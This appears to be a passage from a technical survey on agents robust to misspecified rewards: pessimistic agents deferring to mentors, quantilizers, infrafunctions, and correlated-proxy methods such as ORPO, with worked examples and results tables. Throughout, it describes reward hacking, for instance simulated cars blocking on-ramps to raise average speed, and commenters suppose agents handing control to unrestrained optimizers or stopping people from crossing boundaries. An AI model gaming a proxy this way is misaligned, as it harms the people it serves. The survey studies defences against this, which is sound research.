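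If two wrong models are equally close to the truth, the set of hypotheses the agent keeps may never settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin when the only hypotheses with any weight are two equal and opposite biases. Suppose one puts the chance of heads at 70% and the other at 30%. Each extra head multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 7/3, so with *β* = 0.99 the agent discards the second once it has seen six more heads than tails. After 100 tosses, there is a 62% chance that the agent has kept only one of the two. As the tosses continue, the lead will switch between heads and tails infinitely often, and the agent will repeatedly become almost certain of each bias. As in the earlier example of a person choosing between A and B, keeping both hypotheses would have protected the agent.

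Cohen and Hutter's protection against unprecedented events is less fragile. Suppose the agent has finitely many models, all wrong, but each has a variant that predicts zero reward after the event. Until the event happens, evidence can't distinguish a model from its variant, so the variant of whichever model has the most weight keeps a fixed share of that weight. If *β* is high enough, the agent will always consider that variant and will still avoid causing the event. But the variant must be able to recognize the event, which may be easy for "the robot opens this valve" and very hard for "this action will eventually cause a disaster".

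Cohen and Hutter try to avoid misspecification by using a set that contains every model in a very broad class of computable ones. They argue that assuming the truth is in such a set does no harm, but no real computer could run the agent. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, proposes weights that halve with each extra bit a hypothesis takes to describe. The set would then include the correct hypothesis, or at least the best one that people could construct from existing theories. But a theory that takes 30 bits to describe starts with a weight of about one in a billion, so the threshold has to be extreme enough to keep it. The proofs assume that the set contains the true theory, so they don't apply if it contains only the best human one.

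### Later work

Several later papers rely less on a sharp cutoff or apply it to something other than world models. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers an optimizer that is penalized for departing from a reference policy, here a Bayesian imitation of a trusted person. The optimizer can exploit strange actions that the imitator is too uncertain to rule out. The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which changes the rule from avoiding what the person would never do to "Don't do anything I might never do". Sometimes this leaves no acceptable action, and the system has to ask for help.

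*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) makes an agent cautious by scaling its rewards so that the ones it normally receives lie near the top of the range it considers possible. For example, an agent that usually gets 0.99 out of 1 can gain at most 0.01 from a novel plan but could lose 0.99. The agent can therefore maximize an ordinary weighted average and still avoid most gambles. It defers to mentors at random times and whenever it loses confidence that its rewards will stay high. The paper argues that such an agent can't act on a wrong model in situations that its mentors wouldn't enter, so much of the protection comes from the mentors.

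Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that a capable mentor can be costly or impractical at scale, and study an agent that can abstain when a situation looks unfamiliar. This works only where doing nothing is safe, and it may not be safe for a robot to stop halfway across the ice.

The guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) estimates how much an output would raise the odds of harm compared with abstaining, and withholds the output if the increase is too large. People decide what counts as harm, and the system can consider several interpretations of their description.

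A practical version would have to approximate the weights, probably with a neural network, and the approximation would be another proxy. Bengio and colleagues ask how to stop an agent from learning to find loopholes in the program that estimates its risk. Cohen suggests approximating the worst case by having an adversary search for a simple model that fits the past but makes the agent's plan look bad. The agent's protection would then depend on how well the adversary searched.

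*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) shows that small prediction errors can matter even when an agent defers at the right times. It calculates how much error an agent can tolerate before its decisions about deferring change. It also gives a counterexample in which preserving those decisions doesn't ensure that the agent avoids a particular event.

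## Quantilizers: a set of corrupted utilities that makes an optimizer hold back

A pessimistic agent stays close to ordinary behaviour by deferring to a mentor, while a quantilizer does so by choosing at random among actions a reference policy might take. It ranks those actions by a proxy utility function, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of them, favouring actions that are more common under the reference policy. For example, if the reference policy imitates a person and *q* is 0.1, the quantilizer takes a random action from the best tenth of what that person might do. At *q* = 1 it imitates the person, and as *q* approaches zero it becomes a maximizer.

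Jessica Taylor proposed the design in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), considers an AI system that has to reduce the cancer rate. A maximizer might do this by spreading another fatal illness, but a quantilizer probably wouldn't, even if its imperfect utility function gave that plan a high score, because people rarely do such things.

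This procedure is exactly the max-min choice for one particular admissible set, so planning for the worst case doesn't always lead to an extreme choice, such as the newsvendor's order of zero.

### The set and its penalty

Suppose a designer has a utility function *U* and knows the probability *ν*(*a*) that the reference policy takes each action *a*. The designer thinks *U* contains errors that nobody can correct, but that these errors are small on average across the reference policy's actions. The admissible set contains every function *V* for which

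Σ *ν*(*a*)|*U*(*a*) − *V*(*a*)| ≤ *ε*.

The error can be large for an action that the reference policy rarely takes, and has no limit for one it never takes. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* (Diffractor, 2023) credits Taylor and Vanessa Kosoy with showing that a quantilizer is the max-min choice for this set.

To see why, take any lottery over actions, and let *μ*(*a*) be the probability it gives to action *a*. If *U* overrates each action by *c*(*a*), the lottery's expected value is Σ *μ*(*a*)*c*(*a*) lower than *U* predicts. Multiplying and dividing each term by *ν*(*a*) gives

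Σ *μ*(*a*)*c*(*a*) = Σ *ν*(*a*)*c*(*a*) × *μ*(*a*)/*ν*(*a*) ≤ *ε* × max *μ*(*a*)/*ν*(*a*).

The worst member of the set reaches this limit by putting all of its error on the action whose probability has grown most compared with the reference policy. The lottery's guaranteed value is therefore

E*μ*(*U*) − *ε* × max *μ*(*a*)/*ν*(*a*).

Suppose the designer limits the largest ratio to 1/*q*, so that no action can have more than 1/*q* times its reference probability. The best lottery gives the highest-scoring actions this maximum until the probabilities add up to one, which happens when it has covered the top fraction *q* of the reference policy. This lottery is a quantilizer, and the best *q* depends on *U* and *ε*.

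For example, suppose the reference policy is equally likely to take any of 100 actions, which *U* scores at 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.00. Let *ε* be 0.005.

| Lottery | Expected score under *U* | Penalty | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best action only | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top ten, equally likely | 0.955 | 0.05 | **0.905** |
| All hundred, equally likely | 0.505 | 0.005 | 0.50 |

No other lottery guarantees as much as the one over the top ten actions. A designer who trusted *U* less would spread the probability over more actions. If *ε* were 0.1, the best lottery would be over the top 45 actions, with a guaranteed value of 0.56.

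### Extreme members and a moderate choice

The extreme points of this set are as far-fetched as the soil function that determined what happened to the town's field. Each one agrees with *U* about 99 of the actions and moves the score of the remaining one up or down by 0.5. But the set contains such a function for every action, so some member gives a low score to any action the designer relies on heavily, and the best defence is not to rely too much on any one action.

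The least favourable member is a mixture of these functions that lowers each of the top ten actions to 0.905. It equals *U* capped at 0.905, so it gives the designer no reason to prefer the best action to the tenth best. A maximizer of the capped function might still take the same action every time, and its guaranteed value could then be as low as 0.41. The max-min rule requires an even spread across all ten.

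In the discussion of *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019), a commenter compares quantilizing to pass/fail grading. If a teacher's pay rises with pupils' test scores, every teacher has a reason to teach to the test. With a suitable pass mark, good teachers who care about real learning can expect to pass without doing so. A reply points out that quantilizing works best when the amount of "counterfeit performance" is fixed and finite, and that there may be no such limit if all teachers exploit the test as far as they can.

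### When the errors are larger than assumed

Now suppose *U* overrates each of the top ten actions by 1.0 and is right about the rest. The average error under the reference policy is 0.1, twenty times what the designer assumed. The quantilizer's expected true value is 0.955 − 1.0 = −0.045, well below the 0.905 guaranteed under the designer's assumption. The reference policy would have earned 0.405. Goodhart's law applies because the quantilizer selects exactly the actions that the proxy overrates.

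If the designer had set *ε* to 0.1, the quantilizer would have chosen at random from the top 45 actions and earned 0.56, more than the reference policy. The method can therefore cope with large errors, but only if the designer knows roughly how large they are.

If *ε* is wrong and the average error is really *e*, a quantilizer falls short of its guaranteed value by at most (*e* − *ε*)/*q*. In the example, the shortfall is exactly this limit, 0.095 × 10 = 0.95. Taylor's version of the limit applies to costs that the utility function ignores. MIRI reports that the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that of the reference policy, and that of a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

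In the earlier example with three goods, the shortfall grew as the optimizer gained options. A quantilizer with a fixed reference policy avoids this problem because it never takes a new option that the reference policy wouldn't take.

But ten times the reference policy's cost may still be a lot. MIRI warns that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions often have very good or very bad results. Suppose half of ordinary actions eventually do 1,000 units of good that *U* ignores, and the other half do 1,000 units of harm. These effects cancel out for the reference policy, but a quantilizer might draw only from the harmful half. The average size of the error is 1,000, so an accurate *ε* would have made the guarantee worthless from the start.

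Carey considers a designer who knows only the average net loss that *U* ignores, when the hidden gains and losses on single actions can be arbitrarily large. Exact imitation is then the only policy with any guarantee. Carey thinks this is the right model for a fully general, autonomous task, because any action can have complex knock-on effects. If the designer instead knows that the hidden loss on every action is small, maximizing may be best. In the example with 100 actions, a limit of 0.02 per action would guarantee a value of at least 0.98 for the top action.

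Giving a maximizer a bonus for actions that the reference policy is likely to take doesn't solve the problem. Carey points out that such an agent still tends to settle on one action, and all of the hidden loss may fall on that action. In the example, the reference policy is equally likely to take each of the 100 actions, so the bonus doesn't affect the choice and the guaranteed value is only 0.50.

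The limit on hidden harm loosens when an agent quantilizes each decision separately. If it draws from the top tenth of actions at each of three steps, some sequences of actions become 1,000 times as likely as under the reference policy, so the limit rises from ten times the reference policy's harm to 1,000 times. Quantilizing once over whole sequences keeps the limit at ten times, but makes the agent less selective at each step. The designer could instead assume that the harms of the steps add up, which also brings the limit back to ten times. But that assumption ignores any harm that depends on a combination of steps, such as a dangerous computer program written one harmless line at a time.

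Adam Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, doubts that quantilizing is worth the effort. A natural way to build a quantilizer is to sample from a generative model, a system trained to imitate data such as human writing. Jermyn argues that to the extent the quantilizer is more powerful than that model, it is also more dangerous. The proof above partly supports this, since reducing *q* allows a higher score but also raises the limit on cost. Quantilizing also takes a lot of computation, since finding one output in the top 1% by simple sampling takes about 100 attempts. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

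### Infrafunctions

An agent with a single utility function never needs to choose at random. A lottery's expected utility is a weighted average of the expected utilities of its actions, so a lottery can be optimal only if every action in it is optimal. Diffractor notes that an agent that sometimes takes worse actions therefore has an incentive to rewrite itself to stop randomizing.

The max-min rule removes this incentive because a lottery's lowest expected score can be higher than the lowest score of any action in it. In the earlier example, tossing a coin between two options guaranteed a higher expected score than either option alone.

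Diffractor calls the general object an infrafunction and describes it in two ways. It can be a set of utility functions, where a lottery's score is its lowest expected utility over the set. It can also be a concave score assigned directly to each lottery, so that a mixture of two lotteries scores at least as high as the average of their scores, weighted in the same proportions. A theorem shows that, under some technical conditions, each concave score corresponds to exactly one set that is closed, convex, and contains every continuous function that is nowhere lower than one of its members. Adding such functions to a set never changes the minimum.

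One direction of the proof follows because each member's expected score is linear in the lottery's probabilities, and the minimum of linear functions is concave. For the other direction, *Infrafunctions Proofs* uses a theorem about separating a point from a convex set. The same theory treats sets of probability distributions, called infradistributions, similarly.

The lowest score may be a limit that no member of the set reaches. *On Concave Functions over Lotteries* (Corrao, Fudenberg and Levine, 2023) gives a continuous, concave score that isn't the minimum of any set of expected utilities, because it has no suitable tangent at some lottery. A simple example of a missing tangent is a score of √*x* for a lottery with a chance *x* of a prize. This curve is infinitely steep at zero, so the expected utilities that lie above it get arbitrarily close to its value there but never equal it.

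If a concave score makes some random choice best, the agent is implicitly planning for the worst case over a set of utilities, though it may be hard to work out which set. Diffractor doesn't know the set for softmax, a rule under which an action's probability grows exponentially with its score. A commenter on the post points to a paper on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a closely related method that rewards an agent for varied behaviour and also has a worst-case interpretation.

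### From quantilizing to maximizing

The set behind a quantilizer limits the average size of the errors. Diffractor's Ball Theorem also covers other limits, of the form

(Σ *ν*(*a*)|*U*(*a*) − *V*(*a*)|*ᵖ*)^(1/*p*) ≤ *ε*,

where *p* is at least 1. A larger *p* gives more weight to large errors, so the set contains fewer functions with one very large error. If *s* is the number for which 1/*p* + 1/*s* = 1, the penalty becomes

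*ε*(Σ *ν*(*a*)(*μ*(*a*)/*ν*(*a*))*ˢ*)^(1/*s*).

The best lottery gives each action a probability proportional to *ν*(*a*) × max(*U*(*a*) − *α*, 0)^(*p* − 1) for some threshold *α*. At *p* = 1, the exponent is zero, so the actions above the threshold keep their relative probabilities under *ν* and the lottery is a quantilizer. At *p* = 2, an action's probability rises in proportion to how far its score exceeds the threshold. As *p* grows towards infinity, all the probability shifts to the best action.

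With the same 100 actions and *ε* = 0.005, the results are:

| *p* | Largest possible error on one action | Best lottery | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Top ten, equally likely | 0.905 |
| 2 | 0.05 | Top four, with probabilities of 42%, 31%, 19% and 8% | 0.963 |
| Infinity | 0.005 | Best action only | 0.995 |

To get an optimizer that holds back, the designer therefore has to assume that a few actions might have very large errors. Knowing the average error isn't enough to choose *p*, because the same average could come from many small errors or from one big one. *Infrafunctions Proofs* derives the penalty from Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on sums of products, but argues for the form of the best lottery only at a "physics level of rigor".

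A designer could also define the set by how well its members correlate with the proxy instead of by their distance from it.

### From the minimum to the average

Infrafunctions also include less strict ways of combining several utility functions, as long as their scores are never negative. If the functions give a lottery expected scores *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ and have weights *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ, Diffractor's family of averages is

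(*w*₁*u*₁*ᵏ* + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ*ᵏ*)^(1/*k*),

where *k* is at most 1. This is the ordinary average at *k* = 1. It approaches the geometric average as *k* goes to zero, and the minimum as *k* goes to minus infinity. All of these produce a concave score. With equal weights, they rate the town's three plans as follows.

| Plan | Minimum | *k* = −1 | Geometric average | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
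| Flats | 30 | 55 | **65** | **73** |
| Park | 20 | 35 | 43 | 53 |
| Half flats, half park | **50** | **59** | 59 | 60 |

The half-and-half plan loses its lead somewhere between *k* = −1 and the geometric average. The geometric average also solves the max-min rule's problem with scale. Multiplying every recreation score by ten multiplies all three geometric averages by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. The designer still has to decide what counts as zero on each function.

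Scott Garrabrant, commenting on the post, interprets the same mathematics in terms of compromise. On this reading, a concave score describes someone who gets at least half the good from a 50% chance of having their way and can therefore make deals with others. The best lottery under a geometric average of utility functions is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing gains between parties. The average also scores every other lottery, so it can serve as one party's preferences in a further round of bargaining.

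Geometric averaging also works in some cases where ordinary averaging fails. Garrabrant imagines an infinite sequence of utility functions that alternate in which of two outcomes they rank higher, with stakes that grow faster than their weights shrink. The ordinary average of these functions does not converge, but the geometric average, defined up to a constant factor, does.

If the utility functions in a set represent the parties to a bargain, there may be no single true function to leave out, but the set could still leave out someone with a stake in the outcome.

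### Will the agent keep its restraint?

An agent that reapplies the max-min rule at each step may undo its own plan, as in Sims's example of selling the two urn bets. Diffractor proposes an update rule for infrafunctions that prevents this. After each observation, the agent considers only the futures that are still possible and scales down each function in the set according to how likely those futures were. It then adds a constant that reflects how well its policy does under that function in the futures that are no longer possible. By the dynamic consistency theorem, following the updated infrafunction is at least as good, judged from the start, as switching to any other goal.

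Suppose a coin toss decides whether a town can develop its north field or its south field. If it gets the north field, it will build flats, which score 8 on housing and 0 on recreation. If it gets the south field, it can choose a mixed scheme that scores 6 on both, or a park that scores 0 on housing and 10 on recreation. Averaged over the toss, the mixed scheme gives housing 7 and recreation 3, while the park gives housing 4 and recreation 5. The lower average is 3 with the mixed scheme and 4 with the park, so a town following the max-min rule plans to build the park.

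If the town gets the south field, the updated rule still chooses the park, because it counts flats in the north towards housing even though those flats will never exist. A planner starting afresh would choose the mixed scheme. Diffractor calls this dependence on other branches undesirable.

One commenter objects that the theorem doesn't address the main difficulty, which is how to justify the limit on average error. If that limit holds, even an ordinary quantilizer is unlikely to build an unrestrained optimizer that does great harm, because the limit requires that the reference policy almost never build one. But suppose the reference policy builds one once in every 1,000 actions, and the proxy ranks that action above all others. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 will then build one 10% of the time, and one with *q* = 0.001 will always build one. The commenter expects this kind of problem whenever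 the reference policy is a simple, broad distribution over plans.

MIRI answers that a quantilizer won't hand its decisions to a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre under the reference policy. Another commenter suggests using people's behaviour in a limited context as the reference policy. People aren't quantilizers, so their behaviour can't include switching off their own quantilizing, although it might include building a successor. The first commenter replies that it's hard to show any reference policy is safe without running it many times, and those runs would include its most dangerous behaviour. A policy limited to behaviour known to be safe would probably also be too restrictive to be useful.

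The same commenter proposes drawing simple, cautious boundaries around familiar situations and plans, and letting the worst case become much worse outside them. An infrafunction can conveniently represent these boundaries. But if the agent scores the whole course of events, not just its own plans, it has a reason to stop people from crossing the boundaries too.

Another commenter is uneasy that the restraint depends on randomness. They also worry that planning for the worst case reintroduces maximization, since a good outcome then depends on the set having a suitably smooth shape. They suggest planning for the worst 10% of possibilities instead.

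Randomizing helps if errors are concentrated on high-scoring actions, which Goodhart's law gives some reason to expect. If the designer in the main example instead thought that a single error of 0.5 was equally likely to affect any of the 100 actions, the highest-scoring action would be worth 0.995 on average, and there would be no reason to randomize. Even when randomizing helps, the guaranteed value of 0.905 is only an average over the random draw. If one of the top ten actions is worth 0.5 less than its *U* score, the quantilizer still has a 10% chance of taking it.

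## Training against every reward that correlates with the proxy

The admissible set behind a quantilizer limits the average size of the proxy's errors. A designer may find it easier to say how closely the proxy tracks the true values in ordinary cases. The admissible set then contains every reward function that correlates with the proxy to a given degree.

### Correlation in ordinary cases

Suppose a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers, and the designer wants short commutes. Average speed is a reasonable proxy because, in normal driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But cars trained to maximize average speed learn to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the drivers stuck on the ramps never arrive. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) found in a simulation that this made the true reward about 25 times as negative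 as under human-like driving.

The definition starts from a reference policy, here the human-like driving. The policy produces state-action pairs, each a situation and the action taken in it. A proxy is *r*-correlated if its correlation with the true reward over these pairs is *r*, for some *r* above zero. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

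This correlation requirement is much weaker than the one Skalse and colleagues studied, under which the proxy must never reverse the true ranking of two policies. A correlated proxy can still disagree with the true reward by any amount about a state-action pair that the reference policy never produces. Laidlaw and colleagues tested proxies in five tasks. All five proxies correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, and optimizing the proxy alone led to reward hacking in every task.

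### A penalty for unfamiliar behaviour

To limit this, Laidlaw and colleagues penalize a policy for producing state-action pairs that are rare under the reference policy. Let *μ* be the new policy's distribution over pairs and *ν* the reference policy's. Their measure of the difference is the chi-squared divergence, *χ*², which is the average of *μ*/*ν* under the new policy, minus one. If *a* is the new policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, they prove that

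true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [*a* − √((1 − *r*²)*χ*²)],

with each gain measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. Their method, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), therefore maximizes the proxy reward minus a multiple of √*χ*². The stronger the correlation, the smaller the penalty.

Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, usually the relative entropy between the two policies' choices of action. Laidlaw and colleagues give two reasons for changing it. First, small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of a diabetic patient, a policy that tended to give slightly less insulin at each step moved the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. ORPO would penalize this because it compares the situations the policies lead to as well as their actions. Second, relative entropy grows slowly because it averages the logarithm of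 how many times as common each pair becomes, while *χ*² averages the ratio itself. If a pair becomes 1,000 times as common, the logarithm is only about 7.

In the glucose task, optimizing the proxy alone made the true reward about eight times as negative as it was under the reference policy. Compared with the reference policy, ORPO made the true reward about a third less negative, while penalizing actions alone didn't improve it. However, Laidlaw and colleagues reported each method at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't choose the strength this way.

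### Rewards within an angle of the proxy

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) had already used a related set in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They treat a reward function as a vector in a space with one dimension for each state-action pair. A policy is a point in the same space, and its coordinates are how often it produces each pair. The points that correspond to policies form a convex shape with flat faces. Two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when the angle between their vectors is zero, after removing the parts that can't affect the ranking. The admissible set contains every reward function within an angle *θ* of the proxy.

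This illustrates Goodhart's law. An optimizer that starts inside the shape moves straight along the proxy's arrow, which also raises any reward whose arrow is less than 90° away. When it reaches a face, it has to slide along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

It also gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the optimizer's next step is at an angle *φ* to the proxy. Some reward in the set may be at an angle of *φ* + *θ* to the step, and if that angle exceeds 90°, the step lowers that reward. The optimizer should therefore stop when the proxy gain per unit of movement falls below sin *θ* times its maximum. If *θ* is 30°, this happens when a step raises the proxy by less than half as much as a step of the same length in the proxy's direction would. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, if the gain per unit of movement keeps shrinking, this stopping point has the highest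 worst-case reward of any point on the optimizer's path.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule in small simulated worlds such as grids and mazes of branching choices. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule and in none with it, but stopping early lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule also needs a correct *θ*. If the true reward lies further from the proxy than the designer assumed, they warn that the outcome may be as bad as with no stopping rule.

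### The worst reward for a given policy

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, apply the max-min rule to Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Their set contains every reward function whose correlation with the proxy is exactly *r* under the reference policy. They also fix the mean and variance of these functions, which doesn't affect the choice of policy. If we scale the proxy *P* and every function in the set to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, each function has the form

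*R* = *rP* + √(1 − *r*²) × *N*,

where *N* is any reward with the same mean and standard deviation that is uncorrelated with *P*.

An imaginary adversary picks the *N* that is worst for the policy. Let *L* be the ratio *μ*/*ν* for each state-action pair, and let *a* again be the policy's gain in proxy reward. The worst choice is

*N* = −(*L* − 1 − *aP*)/√(*χ*² − *a*²).

This lowers the reward wherever the policy goes more often than the reference policy, after allowing for the part of the change that simply follows the proxy. Under this reward, the policy's return is

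*ra* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(*χ*² − *a*²),

and the max-min policy maximizes this expression. The correlation *r* is the cosine of an angle, so a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to about 26° and one of 0.3 to about 73°. Dividing the expression by *r* gives the same form as an objective in Karwowski and colleagues' paper, with the proxy reward reduced by tan *θ* times the part of the policy's behaviour at right angles to the proxy. The main difference is that correlation gives more weight to the pairs that the reference policy produces more often.

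Take the hundred equally likely actions from the discussion of quantilizers, which the proxy scores from 0.01 to 1.00, and suppose *r* is 0.9.

| Policy | Proxy gain *a* | *χ*² | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best action only | 1.71 | 99 | −2.73 |
| Top ten, equally likely | 1.56 | 9 | 0.29 |
| Top 48, with probability rising steadily with score | 1.17 | 1.75 | **0.79** |
| All hundred, equally likely | 0 | 0 | 0 |

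The worst reward for the first policy nearly matches the proxy on 99 of the actions, but its value for the proxy's best action is 2.73 standard deviations below average. The third policy is close to the max-min choice and has the shape derived from infrafunctions for *p* = 2. Maximizing ORPO's objective would give a similar policy over about the top 40 actions, with a worst-case return of 0.77. At least in this example, solving the max-min problem exactly is little better than using ORPO.

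Liu and colleagues' Theorem 1 guarantees that a policy's true gain over the reference policy is at least its worst-case return if the true reward is in the set and the policy produces only state-action pairs that the reference policy also produces.

The second condition is necessary because the correlation, mean and variance are all averages over the reference policy's behaviour. Like the set behind a quantilizer, they don't limit the error for a pair that the reference policy never produces, so a policy that produces such a pair even occasionally has no guaranteed value.

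In most of the tasks, ORPO has to estimate the ratio *L*. It uses a discriminator, a network trained to tell which of the two policies produced a given pair. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO's original code barely trained the discriminator. In the traffic task, its loss stayed at about 1.4, the loss of a network that always gives even odds. They trained it for longer, which brought the loss below 0.2.

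### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues used the same five tasks.

| Task | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, gentle acceleration, gaps between cars | Uses speed instead of commute time |
| Pandemic lockdowns | Few infections, low political cost, smooth policy | Omits political cost |
| Glucose control | Low health risk for the patient | Counts only the patient's expected costs |
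| Tomato watering | Number of plants watered | Adds a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler |
| Language model | Score from a reward model with 8 billion parameters | Score from one with 70 million |

They trained policies on only the proxy, with five random seeds in each task. For the max-min method, they tried values of *r* from 0.1 to 0.9 and say they kept the one with the best worst-case return. They compared this method with ORPO and with a version of ORPO whose discriminator had the longer training. In the language-model task, they also compared it with an ensemble that averages five small reward models.

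On true reward, no method won everywhere. A dash means that Liu and colleagues didn't run that combination.

| True reward | Reference policy | ORPO | ORPO, longer training | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | **−666** | −799 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.1 | **−11.0** |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | **−48.2** |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | **9.10** | 7.96 | 8.24 |
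| Language model | 15.97 | **16.51** | – | 16.32 |

The max-min policy beat the reference policy in every task. ORPO did so in four. In the pandemic task, it raised the proxy reward from −12.0 to −10.6 while the true reward fell, so it hacked the proxy despite its penalty. The ensemble had a milder version of the same problem. Of the language-model methods, it had the highest proxy reward (−0.17, compared with −0.21 for max-min and −0.23 for ORPO) but the lowest true reward (16.12).

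The differences in worst-case return are much larger. These figures are in standard deviations from the reference policy's average.

| Worst-case return | ORPO | ORPO, longer training | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −13,500 | **−268** |
| Pandemic | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | **−63** |
| Glucose | −27.5 | −8.8 | **−1.7** |
| Tomatoes | −1.5 | **−1.1** | −1.4 |
| Language model | −1.8 | – | **−0.1** |

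Liu and colleagues also report that the ensemble's worst-case return was lower than the max-min policy's.

The max-min policy is clearly the most robust by this measure, but all of its worst-case returns are negative. Copying the reference policy would have given a worst-case return of zero, because every reward in the set has the same average under that policy. A true solution to the max-min problem can't do worse than zero. In the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks, training started from a copy of the reference policy and ended with a lower worst-case return. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that any of these policies improves on the reference policy, although the max-min policies did in practice. Errors in estimating *L* may be part of the reason.

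These returns also leave out any state-action pairs that appeared to be new, since including them would let the adversary make the return arbitrarily low. In the traffic task, such pairs made up about 0.04% of ORPO's behaviour and none of the max-min policy's. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the discriminator found none for any method. Liu and colleagues suggest that it may have failed to detect them.

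The omission matters most in the tomato task, where ORPO with longer training has the better worst-case return. ORPO produced new pairs at a rate of only about 3 in 100,000, compared with about 1 in 100,000 for the max-min policy. For the max-min policy to do better in the worst case, a new pair would have to score more than about 13,000 standard deviations below average. How plausible that is depends on what the robot could do in a situation the reference policy never encountered.

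### Restricting the set to known features

A return of −5 million standard deviations suggests a reward function unlike any that a public-health official would use. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the worst cases may be implausible and the resulting policy too cautious. They therefore tried a smaller set of rewards, each a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights. In the traffic task, these features are speed, acceleration and the gap between cars. The worst case is then a short list of weights, which a designer can read to see where the proxy is most vulnerable.

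They trained this version only on the traffic and pandemic tasks, where the proxy has several suitable features. They then tested each policy twice, first against the worst weights on the proxy's features and then against the worst weights on the true reward's features.

| Task | Policy | Worst case, proxy's features | Worst case, true reward's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | ORPO | −0.69 | −0.83 |
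| Traffic | Max-min | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Traffic | Feature-based max-min | **0.20** | −0.12 |
| Pandemic | ORPO | −2.41 | −2.65 |
| Pandemic | Max-min | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Pandemic | Feature-based max-min | **0.65** | −0.17 |

The feature-based policy is the only one that guarantees an improvement over the reference policy when tested on the features it was trained on. It loses that guarantee when the test includes commute time or political cost, which were missing from its set. In the pandemic task, the worst reward gives political cost a weight of 0.97, far more than any other feature. No choice of weights on the listed features could have revealed this risk, just as none could have revealed the good that the designer overlooked in the earlier example.

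The general max-min policy lost nothing in either task. In the pandemic task, this was because its political cost happened to be zero, so a weight on that feature couldn't hurt it. The policy's reward set doesn't restrict which features rewards can use, so it can include rewards that depend on political cost even though nobody listed that feature.

The smaller set was still useful. In the pandemic task, the feature-based policy kept a better worst-case return than the general one even after the missing feature was added, and it earned the highest true reward of any method, −9.9. In the traffic task, its true reward was −675, almost as high as ORPO's, but its worst-case return on the true reward's features fell below the general policy's. A designer who leaves out one feature may still do well, but can't use the guarantee as evidence of that.

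Liu and colleagues also drew 1,000 random sets of weights for each of several correlations and measured average performance. The reference policy did worst at every correlation in both tasks. The general max-min policy had the highest average and least variation over a wide range of correlations, while the feature-based one did best at certain correlations. These averages are better evidence than the worst-case returns that the methods help in typical cases, but weaker evidence about the extreme cases that a guarantee is for.

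### Which correlation to assume

The true reward belongs to the set only if *r*, the assumed correlation, is correct. For a policy that gains proxy reward, the worst-case return rises with *r*, so the guarantee still holds if the true correlation is higher than assumed but can fail if it is lower. In the example with a hundred actions, the third policy has a worst-case return of 0.79 when *r* is 0.9, but about −0.23 when *r* is 0.3.

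Assuming a low correlation should therefore be the cautious choice and keep the policy close to the reference policy, but the experimental results didn't fit this pattern. In the traffic task, the policy trained with *r* = 0.1 earned a true reward of −1,428, below the reference policy's −1,004. Across the four tasks for which Liu and colleagues give results at all nine values of *r*, the max-min policy beat the reference policy in only 13 of 36 cases. ORPO, with penalties calculated from the same values of *r*, did so in 15, though those penalties covered a much narrower range than its designers would normally search.

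Training for a particular correlation also did not reliably produce the best policy for that correlation. When Liu and colleagues tested the traffic policies at a correlation of 0.9, the policy trained for 0.9 had a worst-case return of about −9,300, while the one trained for 0.3 had −22. They recommend starting with a moderate value, such as 0.3 or 0.4. But the best value varied between tasks, and the pandemic and glucose policies beat the reference policy only when *r* was at least 0.7.

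Choosing *r* by worst-case return doesn't require the true reward, but it compares scores from different sets. A higher *r* gives the adversary less freedom, so a policy can score better because its test is easier. In the glucose task, this method selected 0.9, which had a true reward of −48,200, even though 0.8 had a better one of −33,300. In the tomato task, Liu and colleagues used 0.4. In their results, that value had the highest true reward and produced the fewest new pairs, but it didn't have the best worst-case return.

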